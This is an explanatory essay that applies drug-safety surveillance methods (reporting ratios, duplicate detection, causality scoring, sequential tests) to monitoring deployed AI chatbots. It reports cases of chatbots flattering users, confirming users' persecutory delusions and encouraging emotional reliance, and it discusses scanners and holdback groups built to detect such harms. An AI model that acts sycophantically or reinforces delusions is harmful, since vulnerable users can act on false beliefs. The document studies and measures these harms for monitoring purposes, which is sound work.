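Shrinkage deals only with chance, not with bias in who reports what.

Publicity can create a signal or enlarge one. If a newspaper story leads doctors to report the event twice as often for the drug in the worked table, 60 of the drug's 1,030 reports will be of that event, and the PRR will rise from 3.0 to 5.8 even though no more cases have occurred. Lawsuits can have a similar effect. Panajotovikj and Mestres found that digestive-tract tumors now make up a larger share of the reports lawyers submit, possibly because of litigation over heartburn drugs.

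*Masking* has the opposite effect. Suppose another product enters the example database with 2,000 reports, 600 of which mention the event. The share of reports that mention the event rises from 1% to 5.8% for all other drugs, and the PRR for the original drug falls to 0.5, so its 30 reports now look reassuring. COVID-19 vaccines could have had this effect in several databases, because they account for 14% of all reports in VigiBase and 58% of those in VAERS. Panajotovikj and Mestres excluded these reports before calculating any ratios, which is sensible when analysts know which product is responsible.

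In *confounding by indication*, the illness that led a doctor to prescribe the drug causes the event. Hammad and colleagues give the example of antidepressants, which can appear to cause suicidal thoughts because doctors prescribe them to people with severe depression. Insulin can appear to cause heart attacks because many patients start it late in diabetes, when their risk of a heart attack is already high. Careful prescribing can also create a false signal. If doctors know that most drugs of a certain type damage the kidneys, they will give patients with weak kidneys the one that doesn't, and the reports of kidney failure will then involve that drug.

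*Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (Liang, 2025) illustrates several of these problems. Rhabdomyolysis is a breakdown of muscle that can damage the kidneys. The epilepsy drug levetiracetam had a reporting odds ratio of 11 for it, after adjustment for age, sex and weight, but epileptic seizures can also cause muscle breakdown. Gemfibrozil, which lowers blood fats, had the highest ratio, 174. Many of those patients were probably also taking a statin, a cholesterol drug that can damage muscle, and gemfibrozil increases that risk. Liang counted only the main suspected drug in each report. The large number of rhabdomyolysis reports for statins may also mask the same harm from other drugs.

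### Duplicates

If 15 of the 30 reports in the worked table were copies, the odds ratio would fall from 3.06 to 1.5, and its confidence interval would include 1. Copies are hard to remove because databases such as VigiBase don't contain patients' names, and two reports of one case may differ in their details.

VigiBase looks for duplicate reports with a program that scores each pair, adding points for details that match and subtracting points for those that don't. A match on a rare drug adds more points than a match on paracetamol, because two unrelated patients are unlikely to have both taken the rare drug. Barrett and colleagues improved the program by, for example, extracting dates from the free text and comparing each report with what is usual in its own country. When the new version flags two drug reports as duplicates, it is right 54% of the time, compared with 41% for the old version.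 It finds between 40% and 86% of known duplicates, depending on the test set. For vaccine reports, 92% of its flags are correct.

A bad duplicate-detection program can be worse than none, because it can remove reports that aren't duplicates. The preprint of *A Scalable Predictive Modelling Approach to Identifying Duplicate Adverse Event Reports* (2025) describes a test of the old and new versions of the program on all 19,042 reports from one African country. The old version would have removed 5,679 reports, almost 30%, and the new version only 286. A doctor checked 15 of the pairs flagged by the old version and found no duplicates. The old version used worldwide data to judge how unusual a drug was, so when two reports shared a drug that was common in that country, it treated the match as a rare coincidence.

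### How well the ratios find known harms

To test a method's accuracy, researchers can apply it to drug-harm pairs established by other evidence, and to pairs where experts believe the drug does not cause the harm, and see which ones it flags. The test is fair only if it uses reports from before the harm became known. Later reports include those prompted by the discovery, so almost any method will flag a famous side effect in them.

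The European Medicines Agency bases its confidence in statistical screening on a 2010 retrospective study by Alvarez and colleagues. They examined whether screening could have raised signals in EudraVigilance earlier than they had emerged. The agency regards the study as robust evidence that screening allows timely detection.

Liang's results are a weaker check. Of the 56 drugs that passed the screen for rhabdomyolysis, those with the highest ratios were mostly drugs already known to damage muscle. The method can therefore recover a well-known pattern from 36,225 reports collected over 20 years, but doctors also had the most reason to watch these drugs and report problems with them. Liang searched the US labels of 54 drugs for mentions of muscle damage and found none for 33 of them. This was wrong for at least one of the 33, the dementia drug donepezil, whose label does list rhabdomyolysis.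 Labels are also a poor test of the method because a harm missing from a label may be a false alarm or a new discovery.

False alarms can outnumber real discoveries even when the method is accurate, as they do when a classifier looks for rare harms in conversations. Screening narrows the search, but someone still has to examine the signals.

### From a signal to a finding

Much of the work comes after the statistical screening. In 2025, European Medicines Agency staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, about two-thirds of them from screening EudraVigilance and most of the others from medical journals. They closed 894, or 74%, and sent only 33 to the agency's safety committee. Not all the closed signals were false alarms, because reviewers can also close one when the harm is already on the drug's label.

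National regulators contributed another 27, so the committee assessed 60 signals. It recommended new warnings or other changes to the product information for 26, including appendicitis with the schizophrenia drug clozapine and abnormal eyelash growth with a cancer drug. It decided that routine monitoring was enough for 12. One signal, about elderly people who needed hospital care after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a formal review of the vaccine. The other 21 were still under assessment at the end of the year.

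Signals from manufacturers fared worse. In a pilot program from 2018 to 2025, companies monitored EudraVigilance for certain substances and sent regulators 61 signals. Regulators considered 13 of them valid and confirmed one.

Reviewers start with the individual reports, looking for well-documented cases with a plausible delay between the drug and the event, and checking for other explanations. Many use the *Naranjo scale*, ten questions whose total score rates the drug's role in the event as doubtful (0 or below), possible (1 to 4), probable (5 to 8), or definite (9 or above).

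The patient with the rash scores 7, which makes the drug a probable cause. The rash appeared after the first dose (2 points), earlier reports had established the same reaction (1), it faded when the patient stopped the drug (1), nothing else could explain it (2), and a doctor saw it (1). If the patient takes the drug again and the rash returns, the score rises to 9, or definite. If the patient had also started an antibiotic that could have caused the rash, the answer about other explanations would subtract one point instead of adding two, and the original 7 would fall to 4, or possible.

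The FDA receives more than 2 million reports a year, too many to assess causality by hand in every case. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, had AI models collect evidence on 1,562 drug-event combinations from 215 reports. A junior assessor then scored the combinations with the help of the models' reasoning. The resulting verdicts matched those of human experts 79% of the time. Agreement was weakest on the questions that depend most on judgment. On whether something else could have caused the event, the scores matched 85% of the time, but most of that agreement would have occurred by chance because one answer was so common. Corrected for chance, agreement was only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

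Case review can make a cause more or less plausible, but it cannot show how often the harm occurs. Measuring that takes a study that counts the people who took the drug, as CDC did when it turned to hospital and insurance records after the first reports about RotaShield. Researchers in Ontario did this for donepezil by following patients aged 66 or older who had started it or one of two other dementia drugs. Within 30 days, 0.06% of those on donepezil were hospitalized with rhabdomyolysis, compared with 0.02% of the others, and the adjusted odds ratio was 2.2. Liang's reporting odds ratio for donepezil was 8.9. The two ratios measure different things, but much of the gap is probably because the Ontario study compared dementia patients with one another, while Liang compared donepezil users with users of every other drug. Users of other drugs are on average younger and less likely to fall and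 lie injured for hours, which can also break down muscle.

Regulators can disagree even when they have much the same evidence. Japan, the European Union and Canada added rhabdomyolysis to the product information for levetiracetam between 2015 and 2017, but the US label still doesn't list it.

### Why published papers overuse the method

Regulators treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, but journal articles often present it as the result. The FDA's data are public, Tan and colleagues list nine free software packages for analyzing them, and the calculation requires no patients and little money. Because 1.6 million combinations in FAERS exceed a common threshold, an author who wants a statistically significant finding can almost always get one.

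Statistical significance means little at this scale. Some of Liang's p-values were below 10⁻³²³, the smallest number the software could handle, and Liang notes that they mainly reflect how many reports a drug has. Readers can easily mistake such a p-value for proof of danger, or a list of drugs sorted by odds ratio for a ranking of their risks. That list would put gemfibrozil at the top because its users were also taking statins. A patient who stopped taking a useful epilepsy drug because of its odds ratio could be seriously harmed.

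Experts developed READUS-PV, a guideline for reporting these analyses, partly because published studies often had shortcomings. Liang acknowledges that the rhabdomyolysis paper omits some of what the guideline recommends. Liang is also frank about the paper's other limits and says its results should only suggest hypotheses. But other researchers had already reported the associations for levetiracetam and donepezil, so those hypotheses were not new.

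The method is still worth publishing in journals because outside researchers may notice a combination that regulators have missed. Liang suggests ways to strengthen their evidence, such as comparing a drug only with others for the same disease, excluding reports in which the disease could explain the event, and reading the individual cases. A paper that does this for an unsuspected harm gives regulators something to investigate. If the harm is already on the label, a high ratio may mostly reflect doctors' awareness of the label.

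## What traffic scanning, user reports and incident databases show about deployed AI

Drug regulators depend on reports because nobody can watch everyone who takes a medicine. An AI company can search its users' conversations and also collect their complaints. Outsiders usually can't see either, so some build databases of AI failures from news stories.

### Users in distress and harmful replies

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users showed signs of distress. It also estimated how much a GPT-5 update had reduced replies that fell short of its guidelines for such conversations.

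| Subject | Weekly users showing signs | Messages showing signs | Drop in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicide | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

The two middle columns describe users and would be much the same if ChatGPT answered every user perfectly. At 1.2 billion weekly users, 0.15% is 1.8 million people. For suicide, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, so the two can't be used to calculate messages per person.

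The last column describes the model, but only relative to an earlier version. A 65% drop could mean the share of undesired replies fell from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. OpenAI gave no starting rate, so the estimates do not show how many people in distress got a harmful reply.

OpenAI's later replay study did measure replies, and found that GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 in live traffic. This rate can't be divided by the share of messages that show heightened attachment, 30 per 100,000, to find how often such messages get a bad reply. The result would be more bad replies than messages that could have prompted them. The two figures come from different months, samples of users and definitions, and a model can encourage reliance in someone who shows no sign of it yet.

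Any search for rare cases produces false alarms. OpenAI also warns that small differences in method can change its totals considerably. Its later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones because it keeps revising its definitions and tools.

How good the 71–77% agreement among OpenAI's clinicians is depends on how common bad replies were in their sample. If half the replies were bad, two clinicians who each labeled half of them bad at random would agree 50% of the time, and 74%, the midpoint of the range, would be about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If a fifth were bad, guessing in that proportion would produce 68% agreement. An automated grader trained on these judgments will also learn the clinicians' disagreements.

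### A week of Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) scanned 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find out how often a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine programming. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-step scale from "none" to "severe". The researchers studied summaries of similar conversations instead of reading transcripts.

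About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In some of them, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. The category also includes invented information, so it is broader than reinforced delusions. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for evidence that the distortion had taken hold, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found it in 0.048% of conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%). The interval is narrow because they found about 720 such conversations, but it accounts only for sampling error. The researchers consider the figure a lower bound, since people who act on bad advice may never come back to say so.

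Classifier errors add uncertainty that the interval leaves out. The small model discarded just over 10% of the relevant conversations at the start. Opus 4.5 came within one step of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but a moderate case rated as severe counts as a success by that measure. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, and the classifier wrongly rated one in twenty of them as severe, the severe count would rise by half.

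The rate also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations. If a new version attracted more programmers, its overall rate could fall even if its advice on relationships got worse. A comparison of traffic before and after promotion has to adjust for changes in the mix of subjects.

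Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, particularly after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They could not tell whether the new models were responsible, because the mix of users submitting ratings may also have changed. A randomized holdback group could have helped separate these explanations.

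### From a flag to a response

Companies have begun to search for problems they have not defined in advance. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that review millions of conversations in many languages, explain what went wrong, and quote the evidence. The judges found problems that users had complained about, others that showed only in a subtle change of tone, and some that users apparently had not noticed. This helps companies find harms nobody has thought of, but they cannot calculate how often those harms occur without knowing how many the judges miss.

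Someone must then decide what to do about each flag. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a small team reviews conversations in which users seem to be planning to hurt others, and it can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read. Spending five minutes on each of the 1.8 million people a week who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent would require 3,750 full-time reviewers, even with no false alarms.

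Automatic responses can fail too. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found that a system meant to warn families failed to do so. Even when a scan counts a danger correctly, people may not act on it in time.

### What a scan leaves out

Privacy rules exclude some conversations from scans, such as the temporary chats that OpenAI left out of its replay tests. The excluded traffic may be the most dangerous. If it makes up only 5% of conversations but contains half of all harm events, the rate measured in the remaining traffic will be about half the true rate, however many conversations are scanned.

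Privacy also limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they could not follow one person from week to week. Some of the worst known cases developed over weeks. If a model agrees with a strange idea a little more each day, every transcript may look only mildly sycophantic.

Companies can loosen this limit for their own products. OpenAI now carries short safety summaries from one conversation to the next so that ChatGPT can take earlier warning signs into account. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe-response performance improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. These results measure the quality of replies, so they do not show whether fewer users came to harm.

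*“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study at a large medical center where 61% of "AI psychosis" cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Doctors there can see an illness that a chat log may not reveal, but a count of patients doesn't give a rate per user. How strongly the 61% suggests that first-episode patients are especially vulnerable depends on what share of the center's other psychosis patients were also in their first episode.

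### Testing whether one group reports too often

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sequential test that hospitals, companies and regulators could use when they sort reports by age, sex or some other trait. The test compares a group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who used the product, and raises an alarm when the group is over-represented by more than a chosen factor.

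Their preferred version works like the gambling test that engineers use to monitor software. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, and analysts want an alarm only if it sends more than twice its share of reports, or 20%. A gambler starts with $1. In the boldest form of the bet, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If the group's true share of reports is 20%, the average multiplier is

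0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1

so the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching $290. If the true share is 40%, the money grows by about 11% per report and typically passes $290 after 56 reports. Using $290 as the threshold lets analysts watch 29 groups at once with an overall false-alarm rate of at most 10%. The real test adjusts the size of the bet after every report.

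An alarm shows only that the group sends many reports. To infer harm, analysts must assume something about how readily different people report. Dai and colleagues define the *report-to-incidence ratio* as the number of reports a group sends divided by the number of harms it suffers. If no group's ratio is more than b times the average, a group over-represented in the reports by a factor of at least β suffers the harm at least β/b times as often as average.

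For example, suppose no group is more than 1.25 times as ready to report as the average, and the test finds a group with at least 1.75 times its share of reports. That group's relative risk is then at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4. If the group might be 1.75 times as ready to report, the same result could occur with no extra risk. The reports alone do not show which assumption is right.

Dai and colleagues first tried the test on myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, using reports in the order VAERS received them. With the threshold at twice a group's share, the gambling test flagged males aged 18 to 29 on March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, and males aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241. With the threshold at three times a group's share, it flagged them on April 5 and May 15. Researchers confirmed only in later studies that young men were the most affected group.

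Dai and colleagues knew from hindsight to look for myocarditis in this experiment. They suggest that a regulator could have got the same idea from doctors' early case reports. The test also does not adjust for each group's usual rate of myocarditis.

### What happens when people report differently

The second experiment tested the reporting assumption. It used data on 183,000 people who were denied conventional mortgages by three large US lenders in 2019. The harm was denying a loan to someone with a healthy level of debt relative to income. Since no reporting system existed, Dai and colleagues simulated one under three patterns of reporting behavior. They divided applicants into 115 groups by race, sex and age, and ran each simulation 100 times with the reports in a different order each time.

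The table gives averages for the gambling test.

| Who reports most readily | Reports before an alarm, threshold 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before an alarm, threshold 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| People with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

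The test usually identified groups that lenders really had treated worse, even when many of the reports came from people with weak finances. But using a more cautious threshold, 1.8 instead of 1.2, multiplied the number of reports needed by between 11 and 26. In the slowest case, one run in 100 raised no alarm within 40,000 reports.

The results also show how far reporting behavior can depart from the assumption. When people with poor finances reported most readily, one group sent 2.7 times as many reports per harm as average, while even the strictest threshold allowed for a factor of only 1.5. In that scenario, a faster test based on a bell-curve approximation, with a threshold of 1.6, raised alarms after an average of 271 reports, but the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

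The method would also miss a candidate model that doubles a harm for everybody, because no group of users would stand out. A company could instead treat the people on each model as a group, and check whether a candidate that handles 10% of conversations receives 20% of the complaints. Random assignment would make the two groups equally inclined to report at the start, but the candidate could change that. A more flattering model might well make people complain less.

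Sharma and colleagues found that conversations they flagged for moderate or severe potential distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation. Users who come to believe something false may be pleased with the model that encouraged them. Their relatives might notice the problem sooner, but they can't use the usual feedback buttons because they don't have access to the chat.

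### Turning complaints into evidence

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a permanent channel for reports about a particular AI system. Anyone the system affects could report an experience, including users' relatives if the organizers admit them. An administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain results would trigger action, such as returning to an earlier model. The administrator could be the developer, an organization that uses the system, or an outside body. The researchers know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI.

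Dai and colleagues contrast two US databases to explain why combining reports matters. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint it receives to the bank involved, which has to respond. Outside researchers have found troubling patterns in these complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no further enforcement or legislation that resulted from them. Staff at the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) look for events that appear unusually often across many reports.

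One example from medicine is an AI scribe, a program that drafts notes of doctors' appointments. A hospital system studied clinicians' written comments on the drafts and the edits they made. By grouping similar comments, the researchers could identify kinds of error that might endanger patients, such as mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule. The hospital system can pass such findings to the developer and warn its own staff. The results are preliminary, and some clinicians gave much more feedback than others.

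Clinicians are also unusually well placed to notice errors in a note, because they were at the appointment, know what the note should say, and have to read it anyway. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness often has no way to recognize a wrong answer.

Informal reports on social media can contain useful evidence too. Posts on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT describing the use of ChatGPT for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Dai and colleagues say analysts could have detected the increase almost as it happened. The posts point to a new use that deserves attention, but they cannot show how common it was, whether GPT-4o caused the increase, or whether anyone came to harm.

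Social media was effective at exposing the sycophancy of the April 2025 GPT-4o update. The problem affected all kinds of users, and the model's absurd replies made entertaining posts, so complaints spread quickly on Twitter. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" during weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines but did not prompt as quick a response. Dai and colleagues think this was mainly because the problem was harder to fix. They also suspect that individual stories are less persuasive evidence of a systematic fault than thousands of similar complaints.

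OpenAI also had direct warnings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025, the month before the update, users emailed its executives about strange, revelatory conversations.

These reports would still have weaknesses if they came through a formal channel. People may not know the channel exists, or may organize to flood it, as they do with bad reviews of a film or restaurant. A developer that runs its own channel can ignore the results or keep them secret. An outside group is more independent but may run out of money, and it can only press the developer to act.

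### Databases built from the news

Incident databases depend on journalists as well as victims. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI Incident Database, where the public submits incidents, mostly from the news. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them. Sharma and colleagues found about 1,140 conversations with severe potential for distorting beliefs in a sample from one chatbot in a single week. These are very different kinds of case, but the comparison shows how selective the database is.

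Abraham and colleagues tried to learn from these incidents whether a given risk was growing. They had to separate real changes in risk from growth in use, delays in reporting, and changes in news attention.

Abraham and colleagues needed a measure of exposure to account for growth in use. For self-driving cars, they used the miles that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Nobody counts how many people make deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people, so they substituted the number of stars that users of GitHub, a site for sharing code, had given to eight popular deepfake programs. They halved each star's weight every two years. Stars measure programmers' interest in a tool, which may have little to do with how many frauds people commit with it.

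They corrected for delay by estimating how many recent incidents had not yet reached the database. For self-driving cars, the average delay was 170 days because a few incidents surface very late, but the median on the curve they fitted is only about 17 days. On that curve, about three-quarters of incidents are on record after three months, so if the database lists three incidents for a month by then, the best estimate is four. This correction works only if new incidents surface about as quickly as old ones did.

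For news attention, they used Google searches for "deepfake" as a rough guide in the deepfake analysis.

### How little the databases can measure

Self-driving cars offered a rare chance to check the results, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. The database contained 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, with none in 57% of months. From 2019 on, it listed between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while the state's monthly counts ranged from 0 to 22.

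The correlation between the two series was only 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match, and allowing for a delay of up to six months raised it only to 0.199. Abraham and colleagues then used each series to classify every month into one of six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The two classifications matched 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise stopped operating after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions fell to almost zero in the state's records, but the database showed a slight rise in incidents over the following six months because the story attracted so much news coverage.

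A calculation based on only 39 incidents gave a rate of 1.67 per million miles between December 2020 and November 2024. It divided incidents from several places by miles driven only in California. The raw count stayed flat as the cars drove more, so the rate seemed to fall over that period. With so few incidents, the decline could easily be chance and is weak evidence that the cars were getting safer.

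The deepfake data were somewhat richer, with 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. After the corrections, the risk appeared to jump in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged. The result held when the researchers varied their settings, but there is no official record to check it against. Because they used GitHub stars to measure exposure, they caution that the result describes patterns of reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk itself.

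Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts have to interpret the incidents because the statistics alone are inadequate. They could identify Waymo's early tests, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its departure in 2023 by reading the individual self-driving reports. These were changes in how much the companies were driving, and the researchers acknowledge that such changes do not show whether each car became more dangerous.

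Readers can easily mistake material from incident databases for stronger evidence than it is. A post on one database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar conclusion to a "study".

### Whether full logs make AI easier to watch than drugs

AI companies could reply that full logs make their products easier to monitor than drugs. They can search the text of millions of conversations in a week and don't have to guess how many harms went unreported.

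Traffic scanning can detect harms that are visible in the text without waiting for anyone to complain. Sharma and colleagues used it to measure a behavior that occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and OpenAI's AI judges found problems that users had missed. Neither a reporting system nor a news database could have produced these results.

A log records the model's output but not what happened to the user. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) discusses medical AI that predicts a diagnosis or a patient's risk. A hospital can keep every prediction, but to find the errors it also needs to know what was actually wrong with each patient. That information often arrives late, is expensive to collect, or never becomes available. The problem is probably harder for a chatbot company, because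 most users have no doctor reporting back to it.

Logs are also rarely complete. Privacy rules exclude some conversations and can prevent researchers from linking the rest by user. A developer has no logs from people who run its model on their own computers. A company could fill some of these gaps by keeping more data, but some people would then stop confiding in the chatbot or move to one that kept no records.

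A company may also have the data and not examine it. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching ChatGPT conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. The company presumably already had many of the conversations that users were emailing its executives about. Its investigators could have used the emails to decide what to search for, and then used the logs to measure how common it was.

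## A surveillance plan for one model release

Suppose the company in the running example promotes its candidate model to all 100 million weekly users, and the model does double the harm. About 200 cases now occur each week, where the old model would have caused 100. At this scale, the candidate causes two extra cases in less than three and a half hours, about as many as it caused in the entire two-week trial on 1% of users.

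### How long the doubling stays hidden

If the company sees every case, it can test for the doubling within a day. The old model would have caused ten cases in about 17 hours. If the company checks the count once, after those 17 hours, and raises an alarm at 16 cases or more, it has a 4.9% chance of a false alarm and an 84% chance of catching the doubling. A candidate that doubles the rate will have harmed about ten extra people by then, roughly as many as in the ten-to-13-week trial needed before promotion.

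If the company relies on users to report the harm, and 1% of cases lead to a report, the expected number of reports reaches ten after ten weeks. The test has the same power, but by then the candidate has harmed 1,000 extra people.

| Share of cases the company sees | Time until ten cases would be expected at the old rate | Extra people harmed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 hours | 10 |
| 10% | 1 week | 100 |
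| 1% | 10 weeks | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 weeks | 10,000 |

A company that updates its model every ten weeks would have replaced the candidate long before the test in the last row was finished.

In practice, the company would check the data before the full 17 hours or ten weeks had passed. Suppose it checks ten times at equal intervals, using MaxSPRT, the sequential test from vaccine surveillance. Repeated checks require a stricter threshold, which lowers the chance of catching the doubling from 84% to about 77%. To get back to 84%, the company has to plan for about 13 checks at the same spacing, which takes 22 hours if it sees every case and 13 weeks if it sees 1%. But it usually detects the doubling sooner than it would with a single check at 17 hours or ten weeks. About half of the alarms caused by a doubling under this plan come by the sixth or seventh check, after ten to 12 hours or six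 to seven weeks.

Adding harms to the list also lengthens the wait. With 20 harms and a 5% false-alarm allowance split equally among them, a single look requires a wait of about a day and a half instead of 17 hours. These times are for steady traffic, but people use chatbots less at night, so the company should calculate its expected count from the number of conversations so far, as CDC did with doses of RotaShield.

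### What to settle before the release

Before it knows how the candidate will perform, the company should write down each harm, its unit and the highest rate it will tolerate. Otherwise it can choose a limit that the candidate happens to meet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) places this step in risk planning, before anyone identifies or measures particular risks. It also finds that most organizations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

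A limit is more useful after promotion, when the company has enough data to certify that the model meets it. Suppose the limit is 1.5 cases per million user-weeks and the candidate is no worse than the old model. In its first week it will cause about 100 cases among 100 million users, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.2 per million. If the company sees every case, it can certify in one week that the model is within the limit, which no trial of practical size could have shown. It can't do this from user reports unless it knows what share of cases people report.

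The company can estimate that share by checking how many of the cases its scanner finds were also reported by users. If users reported two of 200, the estimate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. To test the scanner, the company can mix conversations that contain a known harm into the traffic and count how many the scanner flags. It should keep the same scanner for the whole surveillance period, or rescore the old conversations whenever it changes the scanner.

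The plan should also name the groups of users to count separately. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that developers test their systems against an imagined typical adult and so miss harms to children, adolescents and old people. They propose measures suited to each age, such as how long adolescents take to end a conversation. Suppose 5% of the users in the running example are teenagers, their old rate is the same as everyone else's, and the candidate doubles the harm only for them. The weekly total rises from 100 to 105, which is too small a change to notice. Among teenagers it rises from five to ten, and a test on them alone would have 84% power after two weeks. The company would have to know or estimate its users' ages, which would reduce their privacy.

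### How large a holdback group to keep

The 17-hour test compares the candidate with the old model's past record. If a frightening news event makes more people anxious that week, the count can rise whichever model they use. A randomly chosen holdback group that stays on the old model goes through the same week, so a rise in both groups suggests a cause other than the candidate.

This comparison is slower because the holdback group produces few cases. With 1% of users held back, the old model causes one case a week among them. The company would need about ten weeks for an 80% chance of telling the two models apart, and the candidate would harm about 1,000 extra people in that time. With 10% held back, the company would need about a week, and the candidate would harm about 90 extra people. Both figures depend on a scanner that detects every case. If the company had only user reports, and users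 reported one in every hundred cases, the comparison would take about two years even with 10% held back.

The company could combine the two tests by using the past record to raise alarms quickly and the holdback group to check them. It could keep 10% of users on the old model for the first few weeks, then shrink that group to 1% and keep it for several months to look for harms that develop slowly.

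### Whether it is fair to hold people back

A company usually promotes a model because it thinks the model is better. If it is right, the people in the holdback group get the worse model without having chosen it. A 10% holdback group suffers ten cases a week instead of five if the candidate halves the harm, but avoids ten additional cases a week if the candidate doubles it.

Medical trials face the same problem, and the usual defense is that nobody yet knows which treatment is better. In Merck's rotavirus trial, half the infants received only a placebo, but their parents had agreed to this, and an independent board could stop the trial. Chatbot users, by contrast, rarely know they are in an experiment.

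The defense is good when the company is uncertain about rare harms, as it usually is after a small trial, but not when the company already has strong evidence about a particular harm. If a candidate handles suicidal users much better in every test, it is hard to justify keeping a random group of them on the old model to measure the difference more precisely. The company could send those conversations to the candidate in both groups and still compare the two models on all other conversations.

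It could also tell all users that they may receive either version and let them switch. Because some would switch, analysts should compare people by the model they were first assigned. If 5% of the holdback group switches, this shrinks the measured difference by about 5%, but excluding the switchers could bias the comparison because they may differ from the people who stay. An end date and a rule for stopping early if the candidate proves safer would limit how much the holdback group could lose by staying on the old model.

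The group is also useful because the old model has to keep running for it, so engineers know that the old model still works if they need to move everyone back to it.

### Which version caused the harm

Drug reports include a batch number. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) want reports on medical AI to include the equivalent: the system's version, the hardware and software it ran on, the steps that prepared its data, and any other system that influenced its output. For a chatbot, the version has to include the system prompt, tools and safety filters as well as the model. Users can't be expected to know any of this, so the company should attach it to each report automatically.

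The surveillance plan should record which model version produced each reported reply. Some reports arrive months late, as Abraham and colleagues found with self-driving incidents, and by then a chatbot that changes every ten weeks may have gone through two or three new versions.

If a company doesn't record changes to a released model, it can miss an increase in harm. Suppose a candidate draws the expected one report of harm a week after promotion, but five weeks later someone edits the system prompt and the rate doubles. If the company counts the first ten weeks as one version, it expects ten reports and gets 15 on average, so it has only a 43% chance of reaching the threshold of 16. If it starts a new count at the edit, it has an 84% chance after ten weeks of the edited version. But a company that edits its prompt every week would never collect ten weeks of reports on any version. It can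 instead pool the versions that share a model, and split them by prompt when it suspects the prompt.

Once reports include the model version, analysts can apply disproportionality analysis, with the version in place of the drug and the type of harm in place of the side effect. Suppose that during the rollout, 20 of 1,000 complaints about the candidate concern reinforced delusions, compared with 90 of 9,000 about the old model. The shares are 2% and 1%, so the proportional reporting ratio is 2.

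This comparison ends when everyone moves to the candidate, because no new complaints about the old model come in. A drug agency doesn't have this problem, since patients go on taking thousands of other drugs. The company can compare complaints about the candidate with past complaints about the old model, but people complain about different things in different months. An outside body could compare them with complaints about other companies' models, but those models have different users and complaint forms. A holdback group preserves the comparison, though a 10% group in the running example would report this harm about once every ten weeks.

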